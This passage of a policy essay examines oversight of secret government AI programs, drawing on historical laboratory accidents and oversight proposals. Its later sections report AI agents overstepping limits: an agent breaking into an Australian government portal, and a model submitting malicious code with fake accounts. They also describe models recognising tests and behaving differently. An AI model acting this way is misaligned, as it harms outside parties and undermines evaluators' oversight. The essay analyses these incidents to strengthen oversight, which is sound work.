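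This is a reasonable compromise because the secretary can protect a secret, but members of Congress will learn that an auditor wanted to see something. Its main weakness is that it starts only after the inspector general has decided to investigate, which requires knowing that the project exists. The CIA's director has a similar power over that agency's inspector general and must explain its use to the intelligence committees within seven days.

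### The dismissals of January 2025

An inspector general also needs to be able to displease the people in charge without being fired. On 24 January 2025, in the first week of his second term, President Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general, including Robert Storch at the Pentagon. They received a two-sentence email citing "changing priorities", and their departments then cut off their access to computers and buildings, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*.

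A president may remove an inspector general but must give Congress 30 days' notice. Since 2022, according to Law & Crime, that notice must include "detailed and case-specific reasons." Trump gave neither. Storch and seven others sued and asked to be reinstated. In September 2025, Judge Ana Reyes found it "obvious" that Trump had broken the law in firing 17 inspectors general, according to Government Executive's *Fired watchdogs can’t be reinstated despite Trump’s ‘obvious’ law breaking, court decides* (2025). But she refused to reinstate the eight who sued. They had lost at most 30 days in office, which she did not consider irreparable harm, and Trump could give notice and dismiss them again if they returned.

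Reyes put the rest of the case on hold until the Supreme Court had decided a separate dispute about presidential power. The Court ruled that the president can fire the heads of independent agencies without cause, as Newhouse (2026) reported on 29 June. Congress had protected those officials from such dismissals. Inspectors general never had as much protection, so the ruling may not settle their case, though it is unlikely to help them. In July, Reyes told both sides to prepare for motions asking her to decide the case without a trial.

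Even if Storch wins, he may get little more than back pay and a declaration that his removal was unlawful. The notice rule was meant to give Congress a month to object, but Congress received no notice and that month has passed. Future inspectors general will know that a president ignored the rule and that the court reinstated no one.

While it had no Senate-confirmed head, the inspector general's office still began a review of Hegseth's use of a commercial messaging app to coordinate air strikes in Yemen, as Ali (2025) reported for Reuters in *'Assault on oversight'*. A new inspector general, Platte Moring, took office in December 2025. He had been a deputy general counsel in the defense secretary's office, according to ExecutiveGov's *Platte Moring Sworn In as New DOW Inspector General*. That background should help him find his way around the department, but he may have to investigate former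 colleagues and decisions he advised on.

In a memo of 30 September 2025, Hegseth told the military's inspectors general to assess the credibility of every complaint within seven days and dismiss any that weren't credible, according to MeriTalk. He wanted faster investigations and fewer repeat complaints, and people under investigation do suffer when cases drag on. But the deadline could be a serious obstacle to complaints about classified AI projects. An engineer who thinks a model's test results are misleading may be unable to take the evidence out of a secure room, and the official who receives the complaint may need weeks to get access to it.

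### The classified report on Maven

The inspectors general have looked at some of the Pentagon's most important AI. Maven began in 2017 as a project to find objects in images and video from drones and satellites, and it helps commanders and analysts decide where to look. Croxton (2026) reports in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* that, according to the Pentagon's AI chief, the system has replaced "six, eight, ten" others that the military used to analyse data.

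On 10 February 2026 the Pentagon inspector general's office completed a joint evaluation of how the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images, had integrated Maven. The report is classified, but its title and date appear in the DoW Office of Inspector General's *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026), a public memo that announced a new review that June. The new review is meant to establish the status of open recommendations from five earlier reports, so the Maven evaluators had evidently asked for changes that the department had not finished making.

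In another of the five, a public report from November 2024, the DoD Office of Inspector General found that two policies defining the AI office's role were still drafts in June 2024 and that other parts of the department were unclear about the office's purpose.

It is a good sign that the office is now following up on its own AI recommendations. After the anthrax shipments, the same office criticised the armed services for having no formal way to check that faults stayed fixed. But it will have to rely on readers with security clearances to press for action on Maven. Outside experts cannot tell whether the evaluators asked the right questions, and the public cannot judge who is right if the agency disputes a finding.

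### What Congress learns, and what S. 4656 would add

Congress can examine secret programs more easily than any outside expert can, though access to the most sensitive special access programs may be limited to about eight members. The rules on notifying Congress predate modern AI. They apply to a program because it is secret, and they do not require the Pentagon to report how an AI system in the program performed in tests.

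Senator Kirsten Gillibrand of New York introduced a bill in June 2026 that would require such reports for some systems. The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), S. 4656, would make the Pentagon designate "high-consequence" uses of AI. These include selecting nuclear targets, supporting decisions to kill, running cyber operations outside the department's own networks, and operating autonomous weapons. Before the department could deploy such a system in a real operation, a senior official would have to confirm in writing that it had met a set of requirements, including realistic testing, a legal review, a record of known limitations, instructions for overriding it or turning it off, and logs that investigators could use later.

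The Pentagon would then have to notify the armed services committees at least 15 days before first deploying a category of these systems, and include a summary of the tests. In extraordinary circumstances, it could notify them up to 48 hours after deployment. The incidents the bill covers include the theft of a model, tampering with its training data, and a model's attempt to copy itself out of the system that holds it.

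Putting these checks in a statute would be an improvement, because the Barrier Removal Board could not waive them. But the bill still has some of the faults that appeared in the laboratories. The official who signs would work for the Pentagon, and could be the under secretary for research and engineering, who is responsible for getting AI into use quickly. The 1969 law on chemical tests, by contrast, requires the defense secretary to send the details to a different department.

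The notice requirement applies to the first deployment of a category, so the Pentagon could treat a much more capable targeting model as covered by an old notice, much as Army officials at Edgewood stretched old approvals to cover stronger nerve agents. Because the approval and notice rules apply to operational deployment, a model in training or testing would not trigger them, however dangerous it was.

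The Senate referred the bill to its Armed Services Committee. The bill will lapse if it has not passed by the end of the current Congress in early January 2027, though members sometimes move parts of a bill into the yearly defence act.

### Rules for the intelligence agencies

Several intelligence agencies are part of the Pentagon, so its AI guidance covers them. GAO's survey included two of them, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. The CIA is not part of the Pentagon, so Hegseth's strategy does not apply to it, and S. 4656 would not either.

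The firmest rules for the CIA and other US intelligence agencies are older than today's AI. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act restricts electronic surveillance inside the United States. Executive Order 12333, a presidential order from 1981, requires agencies to follow procedures approved by the attorney general when they collect, keep or share information about Americans. These rules apply whether an analyst or a model reads the information. They contain much less about whether the model is reliable, or whether anyone has tested what it does when it lacks information it needs.

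Rules written for AI are less binding or less settled. In 2020 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence published ethical principles and a framework of questions for staff to consider, and described the framework as guidance, not a checklist. In October 2024 the Biden administration gave all national security agencies a stricter framework, which prohibited some uses and required risk assessments for others. President Trump's later memorandum, NSPM-11, emphasizes adopting commercial AI. The White House budget office's rules for AI in civilian departments do not cover national security systems.

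The agencies must also keep the two intelligence committees informed of their activities. This may be their most useful duty, because it applies even if no one has written a rule for AI. But leaders can only report what they know, as the case of the CIA's shellfish toxin showed. An agency director might truthfully tell the committees that a new model helps analysts summarise reports, without knowing that it invents sources in one case out of a thousand.

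### Anthropic's usage limits

Some limits on military AI have come from the companies that sell it. Anthropic sought assurances that the government would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. The Next Web's October 2026 article *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* describes how the dispute began.

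The courts have disagreed. In August 2026, a federal court in California found a parallel designation under a different law to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two to one. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, a November note from the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. On 13 October, Bot Mutiny reported, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The ruling still stood in mid-November.

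The government has a good argument that a private company should not decide how an elected government defends the country. A supplier's usage policy is also a poor form of oversight, because the supplier often cannot see what happens on a classified network and has no power to demand answers. A customer who dislikes the terms can switch to a competitor, as the Pentagon did.

However, the Pentagon has removed this limit without replacing it. Permitting "any lawful use" rules out only what the law prohibits, and Congress has passed few laws about what military AI may do. A developer that can still influence a model after delivering it may be able to correct a dangerous fault. If officials follow the appeals court's reasoning and treat that ability as a threat, suppliers have a reason to give it up, and the government will then need its own staff to find and repair such faults.

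### Auditors for the companies

The White House has been more willing to have outsiders check AI companies than the agencies. On 29 September 2026, several AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, according to *What's In A Name?*, a November note by the law firm Arnold & Porter. Reuters reported in December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

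These commitments concern the companies' own controls. The reported terms do not give an auditor the right to enter a government program or to examine what an agency has done with a model. The audit would therefore not cover a version altered for classified use unless the department gave the auditor access.

The accord could still help the agencies indirectly, because auditors may find faults in a company's original model that the agencies would otherwise have to find themselves. How much it helps will depend on whether auditors can report unfavourable findings about the companies that pay them, and whether anyone passes those findings to the agencies using the same models. Neither is known yet, because the first deadline is still a few weeks away.

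### Britain and China

Britain relies heavily on named officials inside its defence organisations to oversee AI. A Ministry of Defence directive of November 2024 (JSP 936) sets rules for "dependable" AI, and each organisation has a Responsible AI Senior Officer who oversees how it applies them. The ministry's *Laying the Groundwork Responsible AI Senior Officers Report 2025* (2025) collects findings from these officers' statements and assesses how well the arrangement is working. Publishing such a report is more than many governments do, and having one responsible person in each organisation avoids the confusion that American inspectors found in 2024. But the officers belong to the organisations they oversee, and the ministry is assessing its own system. The outside checks are more general. Parliamentary committees can hold inquiries, as a House of Lords committee did in 2023, when it urged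 the government to proceed with caution on AI in weapons. An independent commissioner reviews the intelligence agencies' use of surveillance powers, which could include some uses of AI.

Much less is known about China. Its armed forces answer to the Central Military Commission, a Communist Party body that Xi Jinping chairs, and no independent legislature, court or newspaper can investigate them. China's 2023 rules for generative AI apply to services offered to the public, and its data security law leaves military data to the commission. At the United Nations in 2021, Chinese diplomats called for human control over military AI but did not say who in China would check for it. There is some evidence of concern within the military. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University reviewed dozens of Chinese journal articles for the 2024 paper *China's Military AI Roadblocks* and found defence experts worrying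 about poor data, inadequate testing and systems that commanders could not trust. The articles show that specialists can raise such problems in print, at least in general terms, but not whether anyone has the authority to stop a project because of them.

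## What the laboratory cases share and how AI differs

Asking the same five questions about eight laboratory cases makes them easier to compare.

| Case | Who knew? | Who had the right to look? | What exposed the fault, and when? | Who could force a correction? | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utah sheep deaths, 1968 | Army staff who ran the test | Congress | Dead sheep, then a document released by mistake, within 8 days | Congress | Yes, open-air nerve agent tests did not resume |
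| Edgewood volunteers, 1955–75 | Researchers and some Army leaders | The Army inspector general, if his superiors asked | A presidential commission, after about 20 years | The Army secretary | Mostly, but veterans were still suing over medical care in 2015 |
| Death of Ronald Maddison, 1953 | Porton Down, the ministry, the coroner | The coroner, in private | A former serviceman's allegations, after 46 years | The High Court, over the verdict | The ministry accepted the new verdict |
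| CIA toxins, 1970 | A few CIA and Army staff | The CIA's director and inspector general | A CIA officer outside the project, after 5 years | The president and the CIA's director | Congress set up permanent committees |
| Sverdlovsk leak, 1979 | The military and the KGB | Nobody independent | An émigré newspaper, after 6 months | Party leaders | No, production moved to Kazakhstan |
| Unlisted vials at Fort Detrick, 2009 | Nobody knew the full stock | The Army and the CDC | An Army spot check, after years or decades | The Army and the CDC | Partly, with another inventory error in 2019 |
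| Unsafe work at Fort Detrick, 2019 | Laboratory staff | The Army and the CDC | A CDC inspection, about a year after waste procedures changed | The CDC | Unclear |
| Dugway anthrax, 2004–15 | Nobody knew the scale, but staff had warnings | The CDC, Army and Pentagon inspectors | A private company's test, after 11 years | The CDC and the Pentagon | Probably |

### Who found the faults

Routine checks found only two of the eight faults, both at Fort Detrick. The other six were discovered through people who were not responsible for checking the laboratory, such as ranchers, a former serviceman and a customer who tested a sample. Five of the eight faults went undetected for five years or more.

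Unlike the other cases, the sheep deaths were exposed quickly, because the nerve agent killed animals on other people's land and a senator was free to publish what he had learned about the test. The Sverdlovsk leak also caused deaths outside the facility, but the state controlled the hospitals and newspapers, so outsiders waited more than a decade for proof.

The people who discovered a fault could seldom make anyone fix it. The two Fort Detrick inspections were the exceptions, because the Army and the CDC could both stop the work. The power to stop work can speed up a correction, but only after someone finds the fault. The CDC had that power over Dugway throughout the anthrax shipments but did not know it needed to use it. According to U.S. Army records, the CDC suspended the laboratory's anthrax registration 14 weeks after the company reported live spores, once Army investigators had also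 found contamination there.

Even regulators lack a full count of laboratory faults, so these cases do not show that inspections catch a quarter of them. In 2016 GAO reported that no one knew how many times American laboratories had failed to kill a pathogen completely between 2003 and 2015.

### Copies, logs and hardware

Anyone with access to an AI model's files can copy them onto a drive, whereas a thief who steals a little anthrax needs a laboratory and some skill to grow more. Meselson's team could reconstruct the Sverdlovsk anthrax leak from preserved tissue, graves and wind records, but the theft of a model leaves no comparable physical evidence in the surrounding area.

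Arms inspectors have often relied on physical evidence too. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) describe a nuclear treaty that banned one Soviet missile but allowed another that looked identical from the outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. Fujimoto and Benz argue that AI has no equivalent because methods for interpreting a model's internal workings do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

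Software is easier to investigate in one respect, because a developer can record what a system did and search the records later, whereas nobody could go back and sample the air over Sverdlovsk. The records are useful only if the developer keeps them, looks at them and lets others see them, and Edgewood's missing files show how easily an organisation can fail to keep them.

The computers that run large models are also easier to find than the models themselves. Hatz cites work recommending controls on advanced chips because they are tangible and come from a concentrated supply chain. According to the same work, however, chips are harder to detect than radioactive material, and hardware controls may do much less good once a trained model has been released.

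### Knowledge that stays with the supplier

The government understood its own nerve agents better than most of its suppliers did, but AI companies often understand their models better than the agencies that use them. When CDC inspectors visited Fort Detrick, the scientists who had prepared the cultures worked in the building, but an inspector who visits an agency using a company's AI model may find that nobody there knows what data the company trained it on. The Air Force told GAO it had too little information of this kind. Contractors also caused problems in the older programs, where clerks had probably thrown away many of the Army's early drug-testing contracts before anyone investigated.

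Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, expect companies to use their most advanced models internally first, and never to release some of them. They warn that an internal version may have fewer safeguards than the one customers get. If an agency adapts such a version, public tests of the commercial product will reveal little about it.

Stix and colleagues also compared AI with other hazardous industries, including experimental aircraft and medical devices. They focused most on biological agents, new chemicals and pesticides, which they considered closest to AI in how fast, how widely and how irreversibly harm can spread. This gives some support for studying AI alongside pathogens, though even the closest industries in the comparison may still be unlike AI.

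### Accidents in which the software acts

Anthrax spores have to be carried, whether by the wind or a parcel service, whereas an AI agent (a model that can use websites and other software to carry out a task) can take steps that nobody asked for. Two incidents in the summer of 2026 illustrate this kind of accident and how long people take to report it.

On 19 June an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of the company's public models was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health institute, then broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the Medicare health scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the response from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament.

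OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing records of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI told Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, in an email to an inbox for tips from the public. Staff there noticed the email almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email. *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (Kobie, 2026) reports the prime minister's complaint about the delay.

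Most of the delay was at OpenAI, which waited at least 29 days after its staff had written up the incident, though the government could also have moved faster. OpenAI reviewed the incident itself, much as USAMRIID did its own testing after its wastewater spill, and said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records or personal information.

The second incident happened at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the British science ministry, during tests of how well several models could carry out cyberattacks. On 28 July, AISI's security staff saw data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026), AISI then reviewed 122 runs of one exercise and found ten in which an agent had acted without permission against real people or organisations.

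AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by an OpenAI model. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer did not accept it, and AISI found no evidence of harm. AISI had deliberately switched on internet access and turned off the developers' cyber safeguards, and it acknowledged that these choices had partly enabled the behaviour.

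AISI published its first report on 4 August, a week after its staff noticed the traffic. Alspach (2026) notes in *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing* that OpenAI and Anthropic had already disclosed cases of models escaping their limits during hacking tests. Testing for dangerous abilities is therefore hazardous in itself. Testing was also hazardous at Porton Down, where an experiment meant to help protect servicemen killed one of them. Rules that apply only once an agency deploys a system would miss accidents that happen during testing.

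A week and 83 days are both short compared with the 11 years at Dugway. But the two organisations chose to report their findings, and both accidents involved outsiders on the open internet. On a classified network, an agent could harm fewer outsiders, and a mistake might never become known to anyone free to talk about it. AISI's week shows how quickly a government body can act when it wants to publish, but it is poor evidence of how an intelligence agency would behave.

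### Tests that a model recognises

Laboratories that cut back their riskiest work before an announced inspection misled inspectors. But observation did not change how the bacteria grew, whereas an AI model may behave differently if something about a test reveals that it is a test.

After the July incident, AISI investigated this by rerunning the exercise in simulations. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model often concluded in its written reasoning, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though less often. The researchers advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning describes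 the situation as a simulation. That seems right, since the reasoning in July also described real people as simulated.

Good behaviour is harder to interpret. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that newer Claude models attacked less but said more often that they were being tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the models attacked less because they were better trained or because they recognised the test.

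Tests could greatly understate how often a model misbehaves if it can recognise them. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real situations but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 80% of tests. Testers will see misbehaviour in 2% of runs. If its successor has the same fault but recognises 95% of tests, they will see misbehaviour in 0.5% of runs and may conclude that the new model is four times safer. At Dugway, testing a larger share of each lot would have caught more live spores, but running more of the same AI tests would only make the misleading figure more precise.

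### Forty months and eleven doublings

Dugway's method for killing anthrax changed so little that an inspector could have found the same fault in 2006 or 2014. AI systems change much faster. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, give one measure of the speed. They work at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, mostly on software tasks. METR records how long each task takes a skilled person, then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In November 2026, it estimated that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months.

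GAO published its audit of the Pentagon's response to the anthrax shipments in September 2018, 40 months after the discovery. In METR's trend, the length of task that the best models can handle doubles every 3.6 months. If that trend continued and a similar audit of an AI program took as long, the length would double about 11 times before the audit was published.

| Inquiry into the Dugway shipments | Months after discovery | Doublings at METR's rate | Growth in task length |
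|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon review, July 2015 | 1.7 | 0.5 | 1.4 times |
| Army investigation, December 2015 | 6.9 | 1.9 | 3.8 times |
| GAO audit, September 2018 | 40 | 11 | about 2,200 times |

GAO's audit took time because it was checking whether the Pentagon had carried out earlier recommendations, not because GAO was slow to notice the problem. The first inquiry reported within two months. An AI audit on GAO's schedule would probably describe models that the audited agency had already replaced. Its test results would be out of date, but a finding that the testers answered to the developers could still be true. Replacing a model also might not remove a fault, because if a bad test routine caused it, the next model would go through the same routine.

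The figure of 2,200 does not mean that AI would become 2,200 times as capable or dangerous. Kinniment and colleagues report that public models manage tasks of up to 27 hours. Eleven more doublings would bring that to roughly 60,000 hours, or 30 years of full-time work for one person. Nobody has a set of tasks that long to test the prediction on, and the trend might slow or speed up well before then.

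Doublings in task length are not equal steps in difficulty either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. It found that moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than moving from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

The doubling time is more certain than the task lengths. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people took to complete the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A 10% change either way would give between 10 and 12 doublings in 40 months. One plausible kind of error could make the task lengths more than twice as long or less than half as long. ErnestScribbler could not rule out a bias from METR using stronger people for the harder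 tasks, which might change the doubling time too.

METR's trend also mostly reflects tasks whose answers a computer can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, describes weaker results on tasks that need judgment. AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, though the newest models came closer than those of a year before. Much of an intelligence analyst's work also needs judgment, so the trend in software tasks may be a poor guide to how fast an agency's AI is changing. An auditor would have to measure that change separately.

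### The case against historical analogy

Hatz's review collects several objections to comparing AI with nuclear weapons, beyond the differences between the technologies. Researchers cannot observe what would have happened under another policy, and those who study one famous case have a sample of one, often with biased records. AI also develops so quickly that the most useful comparison may change before they finish their research.

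These objections apply here too. Eight cases provide more evidence than one, but they are all failures, and most are American. A fair test would compare them with secret laboratories that had similar overseers and no serious accidents, but the records for such a study are mostly classified or were never kept. Nobody can say, also, whether an independent inspector at Sverdlovsk would have noticed the missing filter.

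Another objection in Hatz's review is that governments disagree about the risks of AI, whereas they agreed about those of the atomic bomb after Hiroshima. This disagreement also makes oversight harder. The Army never argued that shipping live anthrax by mistake was acceptable for the sake of faster research, so once the company found the spores, everyone agreed that something had gone wrong. In January 2026, however, the US defense secretary wrote that moving too slowly with AI was a greater risk than imperfect alignment. An inspector who reports that a model sometimes ignores its instructions might hear that the department already knew and had decided to use it anyway.

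Some comparisons are also too broad to be useful. Fujimoto and Benz base their argument on nuclear arms control and, for simplicity, use it to represent chemical and biological weapons policy as well. But the chemical and biological treaties produced very different results, so "weapons of mass destruction" should not be treated as a single precedent.

The reply to the critics is that the laboratory cases are mainly about institutions. Dugway's staff tested their own product and signed the certificates, and CIA officers assumed that someone else had destroyed the toxin. Neither mistake depended on the material being biological. A study of nuclear history cited by Hatz also supports this point. It found that secrecy can severely damage an organisation's ability to deliberate. Some direct evidence already comes from AI. The Pentagon's AI office promotes the technology it is supposed to oversee,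 and GAO found that it lacked enough staff for oversight.

That reply works less well where oversight depended on the nature of what was being overseen. The CDC could close Fort Detrick's laboratories because Congress had made it illegal to hold certain named organisms without a registration. Anthrax in one freezer is much like anthrax in another, so an inspector can learn a good deal about the danger from a name on a list. An inspector can learn less from an AI model's name, because an agency can retrain the model or connect it to new tools without renaming it.

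## Proposals for overseeing a government AI project

Congress gave the CDC power over a list of named organisms, but it has given no agency a similar power over AI that the government builds for itself. Anyone who wants such a check has to design the overseer as well as the rules. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, does this for an extreme case, in which a single project controlled by the US government has taken over all development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at every intellectual task. She proposes ways to make such a project less dangerous, without taking a position on whether it is likely or wise. Most of her proposals would also suit a smaller secret program.

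### Putting a new model to work

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes checkpoints before training starts, between the main training run and fine-tuning, before engineers use the model to write code for the next one, and whenever the model is due to get access to new systems, data or computing power. Using the model to write code needs a checkpoint because, even if the public can't use the model, it could help a malicious insider or take harmful actions on the project's own computers.

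The engineers would test the model and report the results to the project's leaders, its auditors and a separate risk team. The risk team would estimate the probability of each kind of catastrophe if the model were deployed. The engineers would then present a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that the model is safe for the proposed use, to a civilian board. The board could allow some uses and refuse others, and approval would require a supermajority. If the engineers later wanted to connect the model to another network, they would have to ask the board again.

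That last rule addresses what went wrong at Edgewood, where officials tested stronger nerve agents under approvals for older projects. It would work only if someone outside the engineering team decided when a retrained model counted as a new one.

### Reports and dissent

Engineers would have to report at regular intervals, whenever a model showed a capability on an agreed list, and each time "effective compute" grew by a set factor. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms. Hastings-Woodhouse cites company policies that set the factor at two (OpenAI), four (Anthropic) and six (Google DeepMind). OpenAI's, the smallest, would trigger reports most often. She wants the reporting threshold set well below the pause threshold, so that leaders have time to prepare.

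For emergencies, she would copy CRITIC, which the government set up in 1959 to send urgent intelligence to the president. In its first year, it cut the time these messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

Such triggers could have caught part of the problem at Dugway. A rule that staff must tell headquarters if more than 5% of irradiated lots still showed growth would have alerted headquarters years earlier, if someone had kept count. An emergency line would not have helped, because nobody at Dugway thought there was an emergency. The list of capabilities has the same weakness as Dugway's sterility test, because engineers cannot report what their tests fail to detect. Regular reports would partly help, because they require people to look at the figures even when nothing seems wrong.

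An engineer might also dispute the official results, perhaps because she thinks the model detected that it was being tested. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a dissent channel for such cases, based on one at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian reactors. A panel of three people with relevant expertise, ideally from outside her chain of command, would have to resolve the dispute. A surrogate could argue her case to keep her anonymous, and she could appeal the decision.

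A dissent channel like this would have given Nathan Gordon of the CIA a proper way to argue in 1970 for keeping the shellfish toxin. It probably would not have exposed his decision to keep it anyway, because the few people who knew had agreed with him. The tip came five years later from an officer outside the project, so the channel should also accept reports from people in neighbouring offices. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests drawing the panel from the project's internal auditors, but that is a mistake if the complaint is that the auditors missed something.

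### Whistleblowers with secrets

An engineer who cannot get a concern addressed inside the project would need legal protection to raise it elsewhere, and American law protects her poorly. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, the Office of Special Counsel, which handles federal whistleblower cases, has said it is "untested" whether the law covers people who use dissent channels. Contractors are protected if they report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". A report of a 2% chance of losing control of a model within a year might not qualify, because the danger is neither likely nor easy to specify.

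Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that Congress consider two changes. It could write dissent channels into the whistleblower laws, as the watchdog group Project on Government Oversight has proposed. It could also protect anyone with a "reasonable belief" that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely. The second change matters more for AI because experts disagree so widely about the risks that almost any warning can be disputed.

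Neither change determines who may hear a classified complaint. A 1998 law lets intelligence staff and contractors take an urgent concern to their inspector general, who has 14 days to judge whether it is credible. The agency head then has seven days to pass it to the intelligence committees. Congress would need to decide whether that law covered a new AI project, and make sure that the people receiving complaints had access to the project's compartments. Staff would also need to be able to read the project's safety rules. The soldiers at Edgewood could not read the rules for their program.

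### Who could stop a training run

Under Hastings-Woodhouse's pause rules, any member of the technical staff could halt a training run. Senior staff would take turns as the duty officer who carries out the halt. While on duty, the officer would have no contact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. Whoever asked for the halt might have an hour to justify it to the auditors and the risk team. If those two groups found the threat credible, the board and a senior official would hear of it within several more hours. Longer pauses would need more senior approval, and the board would decide when training could resume. The president could also order a halt, but only through the duty officer, because the computers would have no connection to outside networks.

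Factories already work this way. At Toyota, anyone on the production line who suspects a fault can pull a cord that stops it.

Porton Down is a good test of Hastings-Woodhouse's rules because its scientists continued the sarin experiments after one volunteer fell into a coma. The rules might well have saved Ronald Maddison's life, because a technician could have stopped the experiments that day and the scientists would have had to convince people outside their team that a smaller dose was safe.

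A pause rule is less useful against faults nobody has noticed. OpenAI's staff learned that an agent had broken into an Australian government portal only when they reviewed old records, after the intrusion had ended. A project that used models internally would need people who monitor the logs and have the authority to shut down systems in use as well as training runs.

Some officials would worry about saboteurs triggering halts. Hastings-Woodhouse offers a weaker version in which junior staff may only request a halt, and the auditors or the risk team must answer quickly. Letting junior staff halt work directly seems better for training runs, since an unjustified halt would normally last about an hour.

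### The board and its nuclear models

Hastings-Woodhouse's board would decide whether the project could train a model at a new level of computing power, and whether it could use a finished model for particular kinds of research. The board would have the same access to buildings, people and information as on-site contractors. The government would still make strategic decisions, such as whether to negotiate with a rival after a pause. She contrasts the board with the Interim Committee, which advised the president on nuclear matters in 1945. Four physicists advised that committee, but they were not full members and their recommendations were not binding.

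Two existing bodies show how much depends on the board's legal powers.

| | Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Proposed AI board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversees | About 100 facilities in the nuclear weapons complex | Civilian reactors and nuclear materials | One government AI project |
| Power | Recommendations that the energy secretary must answer | Licences and binding rules | Votes on training and internal use |
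| If it never gives an answer | Work continues | A new reactor cannot start | The model stays unused |

GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025) explains that Congress created the safety board in 1988, after years in which urgent weapons production had taken priority over safety. The board has seats for five experts, about 110 staff, and resident inspectors at five weapons sites. It cannot issue rules or impose fines. Its recommendations are public, and the energy secretary must reply to them in writing. The board is legally entitled to "prompt and unfettered access" to facilities, people and information.

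A recent dispute shows how an agency can get around such a board. In 2025 the board's staff wanted to examine a plan to exempt an underground laboratory for nuclear weapons experiments from certain fire and safety requirements. The laboratory belongs to the National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Energy Department, whose own expert analysis had found the exemption technically unjustified. Lee (2026), by then the board's only member, wrote to Congress that the staff had tried for five months to discuss the plan. During that time the agency's leaders conditionally approved the exemption. The secretary never formally refused the board anything, but the board could not properly examine or stop a plan it knew about.

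Licensing shifts the burden of delay to the applicant. A company that ignores the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's questions does not get permission to build or operate its reactor, so it has a strong reason to answer them. The strongest part of Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal is a board that would work the same way, because engineers who failed to make a safety case could not use their model. The CDC's power over Fort Detrick also depended on a rule that made unregistered work illegal.

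Getting such a law would be difficult. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines government approval of new models, mainly those of private companies, and concludes that it would need new legislation and that ordinary rule-making might be too slow for AI. Congress has also been cautious about giving outsiders a veto over national security work. When it created an overseer for the weapons plants in 1988, it chose a board that could only advise, even though it already had the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a model.

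### What a special inspector general could not change

Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that the Pentagon's inspector general or GAO has enough technical knowledge to test a project's safety methods, and suggests a special inspector general for the purpose. The best-known precedent is the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR), which Congress created in 2008. According to SIGAR's *Final Report* (2025), the office belonged to no department, no agency head could cancel its audits, and it could follow a program from one department to another. The Pentagon's inspector general has none of these advantages, which would be valuable for overseeing an AI project that used military money, Energy Department laboratories and an intelligence agency's data.

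SIGAR still had trouble getting information. Federal News Network reported that SIGAR could not compel former staff of a Pentagon task force to talk. In June 2022, SIGAR (2022) complained to Congress that the State Department and the US Agency for International Development (USAID) were suddenly refusing to cooperate, after having cooperated for more than a decade. Government Executive (2023) reported the following March that the situation had improved but some problems remained.

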